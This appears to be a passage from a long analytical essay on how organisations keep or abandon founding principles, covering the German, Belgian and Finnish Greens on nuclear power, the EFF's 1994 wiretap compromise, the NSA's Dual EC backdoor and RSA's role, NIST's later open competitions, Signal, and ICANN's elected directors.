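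Critics on the left were scornful. Jungle World, a left-wing weekly, had already reported that Trittin and the party's leaders accepted a reactor lifetime of 30 years before the talks ended, so the utilities needed few further concessions. The Greens had retreated a long way on timing since their 1980 programme. This looks like drift caused by holding power, because the threat of a coalition crisis only works on a party that is in a coalition. Their aim had not changed, though, and the delegates listed what they had given up in the same document in which they accepted it. Leaving the government would have been closer to the party's original position, but would probably have meant no phase-out at all.

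The Bundestag turned the agreement into law, which took effect in April 2002. That autumn the coalition argued over Obrigheim, the oldest reactor. Schröder had reportedly promised its owners six extra years, and people involved in the talks said that Trittin had known, according to DW's *Coalition Deal in Danger at Green Party Congress*. Obrigheim got a shorter extension and closed in 2005, one of only two reactors to close during the Greens' seven years in office.

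### Extension, Fukushima and the last three reactors

A production allowance with no closing date gives an owner who expects a friendlier government a reason to run a reactor slowly and wait. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition of conservatives and liberals, which was friendlier to nuclear power, extended the reactors' lives, moving the last expected closure into the 2030s.

The extension lasted only months. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan on 11 March 2011, an estimated 250,000 Germans marched against nuclear power, according to *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020). Merkel suspended the extension almost immediately and took eight older reactors offline. Later that month, voters in Baden-Württemberg, a conservative stronghold, gave the Greens enough seats to lead a state government for the first time. By the end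 of May, Merkel's government had decided to close the eight reactors permanently and the other nine by 2022. The Greens had wanted a faster exit, but a special party conference voted to support Merkel's plan.

The new law set a shutdown date for every reactor, which fixed the main weakness of the 2000 deal. But the utilities had not agreed to it, and they sued. The constitutional court partly sided with them in 2016, and in 2021 the government signed a contract to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. Some of the concessions that had angered Green delegates in Münster had protected the government from such claims.

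By then, the Greens could easily hold their position. In a 2015 survey that Jarvis and colleagues cite, more than 81 per cent of German residents favoured the phase-out. The position was seriously tested in 2022, when the Greens were back in the federal government, three reactors were still running, and Russia was cutting off the gas that German industry and heating relied on. The liberals in the coalition wanted to keep the reactors running for years.

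In September 2022, Robert Habeck, the Green energy minister, proposed keeping two of Germany's last three reactors in reserve until the following April. A Green party conference agreed in October but ruled out buying new fuel. Days later, Chancellor Olaf Scholz overruled both the Greens and the Free Democrats and ordered all three reactors to run until 15 April 2023 at the latest. They closed that day, three and a half months behind schedule, although polls showed that most Germans opposed the closure. The Greens had accepted a short delay but kept a limit on how long the reactors could run, despite public opposition. This is better evidence of their stance than anything they did in the decade after Fukushima.

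### The other founding principle

The founders of the Greens had also committed the party to nonviolence. When it merged in 1993 with Alliance 90, which grew out of East Germany's civil rights movement, the joint statement of principles rejected war as a means of settling conflicts. In March 1999, five months after the Greens took office, German aircraft joined NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, whose forces were driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo. It was Germany's first combat mission since 1945. The United Nations Security Council had not authorised the bombing, but Joschka Fischer, the Green foreign minister, defended it.

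The party met in Bielefeld that May, and a protester burst Fischer's eardrum with a bag of paint. Fischer told the delegates that "never again war" and "never again Auschwitz" belonged together. About 58 per cent backed the leadership, which asked only for a temporary pause in the bombing, and about 42 per cent backed a rival motion from opponents of the war. One member argued that the vote was void because changing the basic principles required a two-thirds majority. The objection had some force, because the party had kept the wording of its principles but stopped applying them, much as the dam board's managers did with their seepage rule.

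Gaining power does not fully explain the change. Fischer was still in opposition in 1995 when he began arguing for the use of force to protect civilians, after Bosnian Serb troops murdered some 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. He changed his position because of what had happened when nobody intervened. Many delegates probably had the coalition in mind as well, since voting to leave the war would have meant leaving the government.

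The Greens kept their position on nuclear power but gave up their pacifism over Kosovo. Their members' resolve was much the same in both cases, since the leadership won 58 per cent on the war and 64 per cent on the reactors. The two decisions differed in how much the party could bargain over. The Greens could negotiate with the utilities over reactor lifetimes of 25, 30 or 32 years, and every offer still led to closure. As junior partner in a government that was bombing another country, they had little to negotiate. The Social Democrats had favoured leaving nuclear power since 1986, while on Kosovo they and Germany's allies wanted the opposite of what the Greens had promised. Chernobyl and Fukushima made the anti-nuclear position popular, while Srebrenica made pacifism hard to defend to people who also cared about human rights.

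Opposition to nuclear power had no such rival among the party's own commitments until climate change became urgent.

### Belgium and Finland

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Belgium's Greens compromised much more than Germany's did. They had helped pass a 2003 law to close the country's reactors by 2025, and closure was one of their main demands when they joined a seven-party coalition in 2020. In December 2021 the coalition confirmed the date, provided that closure caused no electricity shortage. After the invasion, the Green energy minister, Tinne Van der Straeten, wrote that "reassessment is needed with Ukraine", Daily Sabah reported. She added that the two newest reactors supplied only 3 per cent of Belgium's energy.

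On 1 April the cabinet approved her draft law to run those two reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, for ten more years. Among its reasons, it cited supply problems in neighbouring countries and a heavy dependence on fossil fuels (news.belgium.be, *Wijziging van de wet over de kernuitstap*, 2022). According to Belga's *Chamber approves life extension of youngest nuclear reactors*, the war and energy prices forced the Greens to agree. The campaign group Stop Nucléaire compared the later deal with the reactors' owner to Faust's pact with the Devil, and objected that the state would bear the financial risk and the responsibility for an accident.

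None of the stated reasons concerned reactor safety. Closing the reactors now had worse consequences, which the Greens could attribute to a war that nobody in the coalition had caused. They had also accepted the condition about shortages before the war began. Belgium got about half its electricity from nuclear power, against roughly 6 per cent in Germany in 2022, so the German Greens were refusing to keep a much smaller share of their country's supply. The other five Belgian reactors closed. A later government without the Greens repealed the phase-out in 2025.

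Finland's Greens had the best record of giving up office for their position. They left the government in 2002, when parliament approved a new reactor, and again in 2014, over a plant that the Russian state company Rosatom was to build for a Finnish firm, Fennovoima. Shortly before the second exit, *Greens’ Niinistö calls for gov’t to reconsider Rosatom for nuclear plant* (Uutiset, 2014) reported that their environment minister, Ville Niinistö, had called the plan strange at a time when the rest of the European Union was trying to depend less on Russian energy.

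In May 2022, Finland's Green Party voted overwhelmingly to call nuclear power "sustainable energy" and to ask for faster approval of small modular reactors (Lynas 2022, *Finland’s Green Party endorses nuclear power*). Its new manifesto also backed extending the lives of existing reactors if the safety regulator agreed. The party still wanted to replace the Fennovoima project on security grounds, according to the translation in Nucleation Capital's *Green Party of Finland backs nuclear*.

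The change came largely from inside the party. Members who wanted policy to follow scientific evidence had formed a group called Viite in 2008 and campaigned for the change for years. All Things Nordic's *Finnish Green Party to back nuclear energy* (2022) offers a generational explanation, which is that older members had joined to oppose nuclear power, while younger ones joined out of fear of climate change. It gives relative climate impacts of 100 for hard coal, 59 for gas, 5.8 for solar and 1.4 for nuclear.

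This fits the theory that new recruits change an institution's aims, though these recruits weighed two dangers differently and were not careerists attracted by power. The Finnish Greens were in government when they voted, but they had also been in government before each of their resignations, so holding office doesn't explain why they changed in 2022. They debated the matter openly and put it to a vote, which makes this one of the clearer cases of revision, although it took little courage because nuclear power was already popular in Finland.

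### Reactors before coal

Economists have tried to measure the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out, which bears on whether the policy was right. Jarvis and colleagues studied the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. Fuel prices, demand and the supply of wind and solar power also changed over the period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. They instead trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about power plants, demand, weather and prices, and used it to predict how much electricity each plant would have produced in every hour with and without the closures. They treated the difference as the effect of the phase-out, then estimated the extra pollution and the harm it did.

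Jarvis and colleagues found that coal plants and net imports had replaced most of Germany's lost nuclear power. Their 2020 working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 per cent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* gives the number of deaths as 1,100 a year. This implies a value of at least $7.6 million for each death, so the total depends heavily on how economists value a life. The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (2022), gives a range of €3 to €8 billion a year, the top of which is roughly a quarter below the original estimate. Jarvis and colleagues still concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

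Morris (2019), in *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously*, had already argued that Germany cut its emissions while closing reactors. Both claims can be true because Morris compared Germany with its own past, while the economists compared it with a Germany that had kept its reactors. German coal plants generated about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, although renewable capacity had more than doubled. In the model without closures, Germany would have burned a third less coal for electricity.

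The economists' comparison assumes that wind and solar power would have grown just as fast with the reactors still running. The University of Sussex's *Nuclear vs renewable energy and the critical importance of independent research* (2020) argues that nuclear and renewable power tend to crowd each other out, and that governments should put their money into renewables. If so, keeping the reactors would have saved less coal than the model predicts. The argument is stronger against building new plants, which takes money and years, than against running existing ones. The Greens can also claim some credit for the wind and solar power, since their coalition passed the law of 2000 that subsidised it.

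Mark Delucchi, a research scientist at Berkeley, objected for a different reason. He told Grist that everyone already knew coal was likely to do more harm than nuclear power, and that the harder question was how much nuclear power the world should want in the long run. Stephen Jarvis answered that the German debate had been about prices and carbon, with air pollution "a second order consideration at best".

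Later estimates are larger but come from less neutral sources. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, estimates that the phase-out had caused 24,000 premature deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by March 2026.

The Greens' own case rested on accidents and waste. As a rough calculation, if a serious accident would cost €300 billion, closing ten reactors at the lowest published cost, €3 billion a year, breaks even if it prevents one such accident a century, or one per thousand reactor-years. The world's reactors have run for close to 20,000 reactor-years and had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. For the closures to break even, Germany's reactors would have had to be about ten times as dangerous as the world average. A Green who thinks €300 billion is far too low, or who refuses to price an evacuated city or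 waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years, can still reject this calculation. But they would also have to explain why coal plants, which were killing people every year, should close later than the reactors.

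## What happened to the opponents of state control over encryption?

In the early 1990s the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) was fighting the American government over who could use strong encryption. In 1994 it helped write a wiretap law it disliked in return for a say in the law, much as the German Greens accepted slower reactor closures, and many of its supporters never forgave the compromise. The software company RSA Data Security fought on the same side as the EFF, but later took money from its main opponent, the National Security Agency (NSA). NIST, the government's civilian standards agency, was responsible for choosing codes that the public could trust, but depended on the NSA for expertise. Signal, a later messaging service, tried to build a system in which its own staff could not read anyone's messages.

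### Keys, spare keys and random numbers

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Each extra binary digit, or bit, in the key doubles the number of possibilities an eavesdropper has to try. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, researchers at Stanford, published a way around this. Each person has a pair of linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the owner of the private key can unlock it. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how this discovery brought encryption within reach of ordinary people and businesses.

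Under key escrow, the government or a company it trusts stores a copy of every encryption key and gives the police a suspect's key when a court allows a wiretap. The police can then listen to suspects while other people's conversations stay private. Critics object that thieves would try to steal the stored keys and that a future government might abuse them.

Keys must also be unpredictable, which is hard for a computer because it follows fixed instructions. Software therefore collects a little physical randomness and uses a program called a random number generator to stretch it into a long stream of numbers. An eavesdropper who can predict the stream can work out the keys without breaking the encryption.

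### Control before the 1990s

In July 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers. Without mentioning his employer, he warned that publishing research on encryption might violate arms export laws. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts that Stanford's lawyer thought Hellman could legally go on publishing, but told him that the university could not go to jail for him. That October, Hellman presented his students' work at a conference himself, because a professor could better withstand a long court case.

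Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director that summer, first sought a law restricting research on encryption, like the one on atomic energy. When that failed, he persuaded researchers to send papers to the agency voluntarily before publishing them. They had submitted twenty-five papers by 1982 without mishap, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019). The system lasted about a decade and collapsed as the uses of encryption multiplied.

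The NSA had more success with research grants and technical standards. It reviewed grant applications on encryption and influenced the standard for commercial encryption, which critics in the 1970s suspected it of sabotaging. In 1979 Inman called that accusation "totally false". A declassified NSA history shows that the agency had asked IBM, which designed the code, to cut its key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56, which made the key 256 times quicker to find by trial than a 64-bit one. Companies preferred approved standards, so a weak standard could limit encryption without a law against strong codes.

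The NSA's opponents also had interests of their own. Hellman later admitted that during the dispute he had stopped asking what was right because he wanted to make an impact. He realised this while watching a documentary about the scientists who built the atomic bomb.

### The Clipper chip

Congress tried to separate the NSA from civilian encryption in the Computer Security Act of 1987. The Act made the standards agency, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), responsible for the security of the government's unclassified computers. But Congress also told NIST to draw on the NSA's technical advice, and NIST had few cryptographers of its own.

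In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls using a method the NSA had designed and kept secret. The government would split a copy of each chip's key between two agencies, and police with a warrant could obtain both parts. NIST adopted the scheme as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994, although nearly all of the several hundred public comments opposed it.

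The EFF opposed the government's Clipper chip, and RSA campaigned against it with posters showing a sinking ship and the words "Sink Clipper!". The campaign served RSA's business interests, because the chip would have competed with the encryption that RSA sold. Other companies sided with the government, and AT&T agreed to sell telephones with the chip. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could fake the data that police needed to identify the key, which would keep the encryption working but prevent the wiretap.

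The administration then tried escrow schemes run by companies, offering looser export rules to firms that kept copies of their customers' keys. It abandoned these too, and by the end of 1999 it had lifted most export limits on encryption. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed participants in the dispute and concluded that the decisive argument was a commercial one, that escrow would hold back American technology companies abroad. Just over a fifth of the 55 people they approached agreed to take part, so their conclusion relies on a small group with reputations to protect. If Jarvis and Martin are right, the campaigners won largely because they had rich allies with the same interests.

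### The wiretap bargain

The dispute over telephone networks was harder for the EFF, because money could satisfy its corporate allies. The FBI wanted telephone companies to build their new digital networks so that police could still tap them. The EFF had helped defeat several versions of this proposal since 1992. In 1994 Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Don Edwards, who had also helped block it, concluded that some version would pass that year. They drafted a narrower bill and asked the EFF for help.

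In its statement on their bill, EFF (1994) listed what the negotiations had achieved:

- Police would need a court order, based on specific facts, to see records of whom someone had emailed or what they had read online. Previously a subpoena with no judge involved had been enough.
- Telephone companies could not reveal a caller's location under the loosest kind of surveillance order.
- An employee of the telephone company would have to start every wiretap, so police could not do so remotely.
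- Companies could go on offering encryption, and would have to decode a message only if they held the key.
- The duty to make networks tappable would not apply to the internet, email or online services.

The EFF's policy director, Jerry Berman, said the organisation still thought the law unnecessary, but that if Congress passed one, it should look like this bill. *Cyberspace confrontation* (Garfinkel, 1994, Boston Globe) reported that the EFF then supported the bill's passage, almost alone among civil liberties groups. Both houses passed it by voice vote in October as the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA).

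Members felt betrayed. Len Tower, a programmer in Cambridge, Massachusetts, said the EFF was supposed to protect people's rights and had not. Another member, Michael Riddle, accepted that the bill might have passed anyway but thought a strong campaign could have put the FBI in a much more embarrassing position. Marc Rotenberg, who ran a rival privacy group, made the most serious charge, that the EFF's objections disappeared when the telephone companies' objections did. The final law set aside $500 million to pay the companies for changing their networks.

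The EFF's finances gave him some grounds for suspicion. It received about $1.05 million in contributions in 1993, of which $155,000 came from telecommunications companies. AT&T and Microsoft gave $75,000 each. The companies had said the changes would cost five to ten times the $500 million on offer, and the EFF wanted them to have to comply only as far as the government paid. But it argued that this would limit surveillance as well as protect customers from the cost. Because this aim also suited its donors, the outcome can't prove or rule out their influence.

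The EFF's leaders said their critics did not understand politics. Its director, Andrew Taubman, said nobody on its staff had wanted to support a wiretap bill, but they had promised to be effective, which meant making such choices. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder, thought their work deserved more praise than criticism.

Their defence depends on whether the bill would have passed without them. Leahy and Edwards, who were better placed than most to know, thought it would have. But the EFF's support made the bill easier to pass, and nobody can now tell by how much. Under Selznick's account of co-optation, a campaigner who accepts a formal seat gets blame and little power. The EFF got the blame, but it also won real protections. The one on encryption mattered more than the members could have known. According to MIT OpenCourseWare (2005), top secret papers, since declassified, described plans from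 1991 to use the wiretap proposal as a "beachhead" for dealing with encryption. The clause that left encryption alone kept officials from using CALEA this way.

The exclusion of the internet was less durable. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the law to broadband providers and many internet telephone services. A federal appeals court upheld the extension the next year. In 2024 investigators found that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into American telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The breach supports the EFF's original objection to building such systems, but it does not show that refusing to negotiate in 1994 would have kept them from being built.

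### Leaving Washington

In October 1994 the EFF's board decided to stop taking part in Washington insider politics. It also fired Berman that month, according to Meeks (1994), in *Changes in the Wind At EFF*. Berman called this "baloney" and suggested that he might have wanted to leave. Meeks attributed the firing to poor management of staff and money, and reported that most of the board thought Berman had done an excellent job on the wiretap bill. The board's broader objection was that the EFF had become an organisation of Washington insiders under Berman, and it wanted the EFF to return to its grassroots supporters.

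Berman took the policy staff with him and founded the Center for Democracy and Technology, which continued to negotiate over legislation. AT&T, Bell Atlantic, Apple and Microsoft provided some of the center's first money. In 1993 these companies had given the EFF a total of $235,000, more than a fifth of its contributions that year, so the board risked a large part of the EFF's income by withdrawing from Washington.

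The EFF moved to San Francisco in 1995. Barlow later told Fox News that Washington organisations care above all about "keeping a place at the table" and so are inclined to make deals. His concern about access was similar to Michels's fear that officials would avoid risks to protect the organisation. The EFF gave up that access. The drawback was that it now had to challenge bad laws in court after Congress had passed them. When it reopened a Washington office about a decade later, it hired lawyers for court cases and freedom of information requests, and said that they would not lobby.

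The strategy suited the dispute over export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, had written a short program that turned a legally exportable tool for checking data into an encryption program. The government would not let him publish it freely. In 1995 the EFF sponsored his lawsuit, arguing that software is speech and that the government could not demand a licence for it. A federal judge agreed in 1996. After President Clinton moved the controls from the State Department to the Commerce Department, the judge ruled against the new version too. An appeals court also sided with Bernstein in 1999. It then agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide.

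Cindy Cohn, Bernstein's lawyer, was the EFF's executive director when Privacy Guides interviewed her in April 2026 (*Interview with EFF Executive Director Cindy Cohn*). Such continuity is unusual, and it may help to explain why the EFF has kept mainly to litigation and open opposition. It has also worked on legislation, helping to sponsor a 2015 California law that requires police to get a warrant for electronic messages. It joined the web's main standards body too, but resigned in 2017 when that body approved a standard the EFF opposed. The 1994 bargain was the EFF's clearest departure from its original stance, and it lasted less than a year.

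### A generator with a hidden key

The NSA also stopped seeking public approval for control over encryption and worked on the standards instead. In the early 2000s it designed a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC. In simplified form, the generator starts from a secret number *s* and two fixed, public points on a curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step it outputs *s* × *Q* and uses *s* × *P* to make its next secret. This special kind of multiplication is easy to do, but nobody knows how to reverse it in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, so an eavesdropper who sees the output should learn nothing about *s*.

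However, suppose that whoever chose the points made *P* equal to *d* × *Q* for some number *d*, and kept *d*. They can multiply any output by *d*:

*d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*.

The result is the generator's next secret, which lets them predict everything it will produce. The real generator drops the first 16 bits of each output, but that leaves only about 65,000 possibilities to try. Nobody can tell from *P* and *Q* alone whether whoever chose them kept *d*.

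*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how the generator got through the standards process. Bernstein had sued the government, so he was hardly neutral, but the paper quotes the officials' emails. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked where *Q* came from. Don Johnson, who was working on a parallel American standard, replied that *Q* was in essence a public key with a corresponding private key. He added that the designers could have generated *Q* openly, but the NSA had blocked the idea and he could not discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood why this mattered.

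Other experts objected for more ordinary reasons. Dual EC was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and in 2006 researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that its numbers were not properly random. NIST still included it in its standard that June, partly because it relied on the NSA to judge the NSA's own design. In notes on a draft, Kelsey wrote that he had reached the limit of his competence and asked whether "one of the NSA guys" could look the passage over.

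In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly described how the hidden key would work. NIST refused to withdraw the generator because it had no evidence that anyone held the key. This put the burden of proof in the wrong place, since a spy agency that held the key would not say so. NIST could have removed the danger by generating a new *Q* in public.

NIST may have trusted the NSA too much because some of the agency's unexplained changes to the 1970s encryption standard had turned out to strengthen it. But the NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American communications, so it has reasons to strengthen some standards and weaken others. In September 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which appeared to confirm that the agency had deliberately built the weakness into Dual EC. NIST told people to stop using Dual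 EC that month and withdrew its support the following April, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014).

A hidden key can also help people its designer never meant to help. In 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed that intruders had altered the software in its firewalls, which used Dual EC with a different *Q*. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced Juniper's *Q* with one of their own.

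### RSA's ten million dollars

Menn reported in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Reuters, December 2013) that RSA had accepted $10 million to make Dual EC the default generator in BSafe, its toolkit for software developers. Menn relied on two sources familiar with the contract. Developers could choose a different generator, but many people leave defaults unchanged.

RSA had changed a great deal since the "Sink Clipper!" posters. Security Dynamics, a Massachusetts company, bought it in 1996 and later took its name. Jim Bidzos, who had led the campaign, stepped down as chief executive in 1999, and Art Coviello eventually took his place. The laboratory moved from Silicon Valley to Massachusetts, and many of its top engineers left. Victor Chan, a former head of engineering, recalled in the fuller text of Menn's story in the Lincoln Daily News that when he joined, the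 labs had ten people "and we were fighting the NSA". Employees said business leaders had handled the contract and few of the researchers who might have raised an alarm were left. In 2006 the data storage company EMC bought RSA.

The sum was more than a third of what the division responsible for BSafe had earned the year before, but only about 3 per cent of RSA's $310 million revenue in 2005. The company as a whole did not need the money, while the division, by then a small part of a firm that mostly sold other things, had more to gain. Menn reports that by 2006 RSA and many other technology companies saw the government as a partner against foreign hackers, which may have mattered more than the payment.

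RSA replied the next day in a statement that Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) reprints with commentary. RSA said it had chosen Dual EC as the default in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and that customers could always pick another generator. It said it had relied on NIST to settle doubts that arose in 2007. RSA denied ever entering a contract with the intention of weakening its products, but it did not deny receiving $10 million.

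The denial is plausible on the question of intent. Several employees who spoke to Menn thought the NSA had misled the company, and Princeton CITP agrees that RSA probably did not know of the flaw when it signed. But there were warnings. According to *A few more notes on NSA random number* (2013), a patent application shows that some members of the committee drafting the parallel American standard, to which RSA belonged, had reason to suspect a back door.

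RSA's conduct after 2007 is harder to defend. The company kept Dual EC as the default for six more years, although cryptographers had publicly explained the danger and NIST had never told anyone to make it the default. RSA said it had relied on NIST's judgement, but it adopted the generator before NIST approved it. An official familiar with the process told Menn that the NSA then won NIST's approval by citing the generator's early use inside the government.

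RSA is one of the stronger cases for the theory that an institution changes because its people do. Most of the dozen current and former employees Menn interviewed thought the company had been wrong to sign the contract. Its old stance survived among people who no longer made the decisions or no longer worked there. But that stance had also helped sales in the 1990s, so the early campaign never showed what RSA would do if someone offered to pay it to do the opposite.

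### NIST after the scandal

In late 2013, NIST's director, Patrick Gallagher, asked the agency's outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to review how it set encryption standards. The committee consulted a panel of experts that included Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet. Its July 2014 report called for NIST to hire more cryptographers and make its decisions more openly (Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, 2014). According to SecurityWeek, the committee said that NIST could ask for the NSA's advice but had to be able to analyse and reject it. The committee also asked NIST's managers to seek changes to the required dealings with the NSA wherever these hindered good standards. Congress had given the new nuclear regulator its own research office in 1974 for much the same reason.

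NIST had already used a better method. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a replacement for the 56-bit standard of the 1970s. It published fifteen candidates and asked everyone to attack them, and the designers attacked each other's. In 2000 it chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). NIST depended less on the NSA in this competition because hundreds of outsiders checked the designs. But it did not extend the practice to the rest of its work, and it approved Dual EC less than five years after finishing AES.

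NIST used the same open approach for its next large project. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key methods in use since the 1970s, so in 2016 NIST asked for replacements. It accepted 69 candidates. One of them, SIKE, passed several rounds of review before two researchers broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a single processor core. A small closed committee might well have approved SIKE. NIST published the first three post-quantum standards in August 2024 and chose another method in March 2025, with a final standard planned for 2027.

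Open competition has not ended suspicion of NIST. Bernstein, who had an interest in the result because he had designed competing entries, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the NSA. He later accused it of overstating the security of one version of the winning method, but NIST and other cryptographers rejected his calculation. He could make his argument because the candidates and most of the analysis were public. In 2007, by contrast, critics of Dual EC could show that a hidden key was possible but could not find out where *Q* had come from.

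Inman also changed his mind about civilian encryption. Decades after he tried to restrict it, he told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would now want to know how quickly strong codes could reach the companies that needed them. He cited the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter jet. By then he had seen new evidence of the danger of weak encryption, and he no longer ran an agency that benefited from it.

### Signal

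Many opponents of Clipper wanted technology that would make trust in institutions unnecessary. In a 1991 speech quoted in the encyclopaedia entry *Cypherpunk*, John Gilmore, who co-founded the EFF in 1990, asked for a guarantee of privacy "with physics and mathematics, not with laws". The best-known attempt to provide such a guarantee is Signal, an app that encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. The security researcher known as Moxie Marlinspike launched it in 2014. WhatsApp adopted Signal's encryption method for more than a billion users in 2016, which made a small group of programmers very influential.

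A non-profit foundation has run Signal since 2018. Brian Acton, a founder of WhatsApp, started the foundation with $50 million after leaving Facebook, WhatsApp's owner, in a dispute over how to make money from the app. Public filings list his support as an interest-free loan, not due for decades. The foundation sells no advertising and has no shareholders, so it does not gain by collecting data. When a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded a user's records in 2016, Signal could provide only the dates the account was created and last connected.

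Signal's leaders have also threatened to leave countries that demand access to messages. Meredith Whittaker, its president, said in 2023 that it would "absolutely, 100% walk" from Britain if a new online safety law forced it to weaken its encryption. Parliament passed the law, but ministers said they would not require scanning until it was technically feasible, so Signal stayed. Whittaker made similar threats over a Swedish proposal in 2025 and over a European Union plan to scan messages for images of child abuse. By the end of 2025, none of these governments had forced Signal to choose between weakening its encryption and leaving.

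The threats are believable partly because Signal would lose little money by leaving. A company that sells advertising loses income with every user it loses, but each Signal user costs the foundation money, and donations need not come from the country it leaves. Leaving would still reduce Signal's reach and take protection away from people, which matters to an organisation with its aims. Signal has already accepted such losses in China and Iran, which blocked the service in 2021, and in Russia, which did so in 2024. It did not give those governments access in order to be unblocked.

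Signal has still made compromises. Users must register with a telephone number, which links an account to a real person, although since 2024 they have been able to hide the number from others. This requirement limits spam and helps users find friends. In 2023 the foundation said it was spending about $6 million a year on registration messages, out of a budget it expected to reach $50 million by 2025. In 2020 Signal began storing encrypted copies of users' contacts on its servers, protected by a PIN. Some cryptographers objected that many people choose weak PINs and that the protection against guessing them depended on a security feature in Intel's processors, which researchers had repeatedly broken. In 2025 Signal introduced its first paid feature, storage for encrypted backups.

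Signal also depends on much larger companies. It once disguised its traffic as ordinary traffic to Google and Amazon, so that censors in countries such as Egypt and Oman could not block it without blocking those services too. In 2018 both companies ended this, and Amazon threatened to suspend Signal's account. Signal gave up the technique without an equivalent replacement. An outage at Amazon's data centres in October 2025 took Signal offline for many users, and Whittaker said that only a few companies could provide the global infrastructure it needed.

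The largest concession was Marlinspike's refusal to let independent servers connect to Signal's network, which kept power over the network in Signal's hands. Email users, by contrast, can choose among thousands of providers that exchange messages. Marlinspike argued in 2016 that a service with many independent operators could not improve quickly enough to compete. He had a good case, since a single organisation can deliver a security improvement to everyone at once, as Signal did in 2023 when it added one of NIST's post-quantum methods alongside its existing encryption. But users then rely on one foundation to send them honest updates, and no outside body can veto its decisions. Signal publishes the app's source code, so experts can check whether a new version still keeps messages private.

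## Did the internet's governing bodies keep limits on their own power?

Email works across thousands of independent providers because their computers follow the same published rules and look up addresses in the same directory. Nobody owns the internet as a whole, but a few organisations look after the parts everyone has to share.

The directory is the domain name system. Computers use its master list of endings, the root, to find which organisation keeps the full list of names under an ending such as .org. That organisation, called a *registry*, charges a yearly wholesale fee for each name, and retailers called registrars sell the names to the public. Only one registry can run .org, and a charity that has printed its .org address on its materials for twenty years can't easily switch to another ending.

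A *technical standard* is an agreed description of how machines should communicate, such as the messages a browser and a website exchange to set up an encrypted connection. Standards are voluntary, but a browser that ignored this one could not load most websites. The people who write standards therefore help determine who can read internet traffic and what small companies can build.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) oversees the internet's domain names. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards for carrying traffic, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for web pages. The Internet Society, a charity, owns the .org registry and helps fund the IETF.

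### Elected directors

When the US government handed management of the internet's naming system to ICANN in 1998, it feared that a faction might take control of the organization. One of ICANN's early safeguards was a plan for ordinary internet users to elect nine of its nineteen directors.

ICANN's board cut the number of elected seats before anyone had voted. It put only five seats up for election in 2000, and the nine original, unelected directors chose four of themselves to stay on. The Harvard Crimson (2000) reports that only one director objected. Michael Froomkin, a law professor, told the paper that ICANN had promised nine elected seats and that the directors had "entrenched themselves".

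According to ICANN (2000), more than 76,000 people activated memberships for the online vote, which elected one director from each of five world regions. Observers from the Carter Center, which monitors elections, thought the voting technology worked well. But the center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections* describes the election as experimental, because it was difficult to run one with the guarantees the monitors wanted. The North American seat went to Karl Auerbach, a Cisco engineer and fierce critic of ICANN. He received 1,075 votes to his nearest rival's 771, according to ClickZ's *The Election Is Over* (2000).

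In February 2002 ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, proposed replacing the elected directors with people nominated by governments. Lynn argued that voters who selected themselves, and whose identities nobody could properly check, were easy to capture. He thought governments, despite their faults, had a better-tested claim to represent the public. That June the board approved a revised plan, under which a nominating committee would choose many of the directors. *Directors Approve Lynn Reform* (Wagner 2002) reported complaints that the plan gave seats to business and government but none to the public.

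Lynn had a point about the electorate. If about a thousand votes could win a continent's seat, a large company could have won one by enrolling its staff. But the board had cut the elected seats from nine to five before the election, so it could not have been responding to anything the election revealed, and the people who made the cut kept the other four seats. The cut looks like drift, even if Lynn was right about the rest of the retreat.

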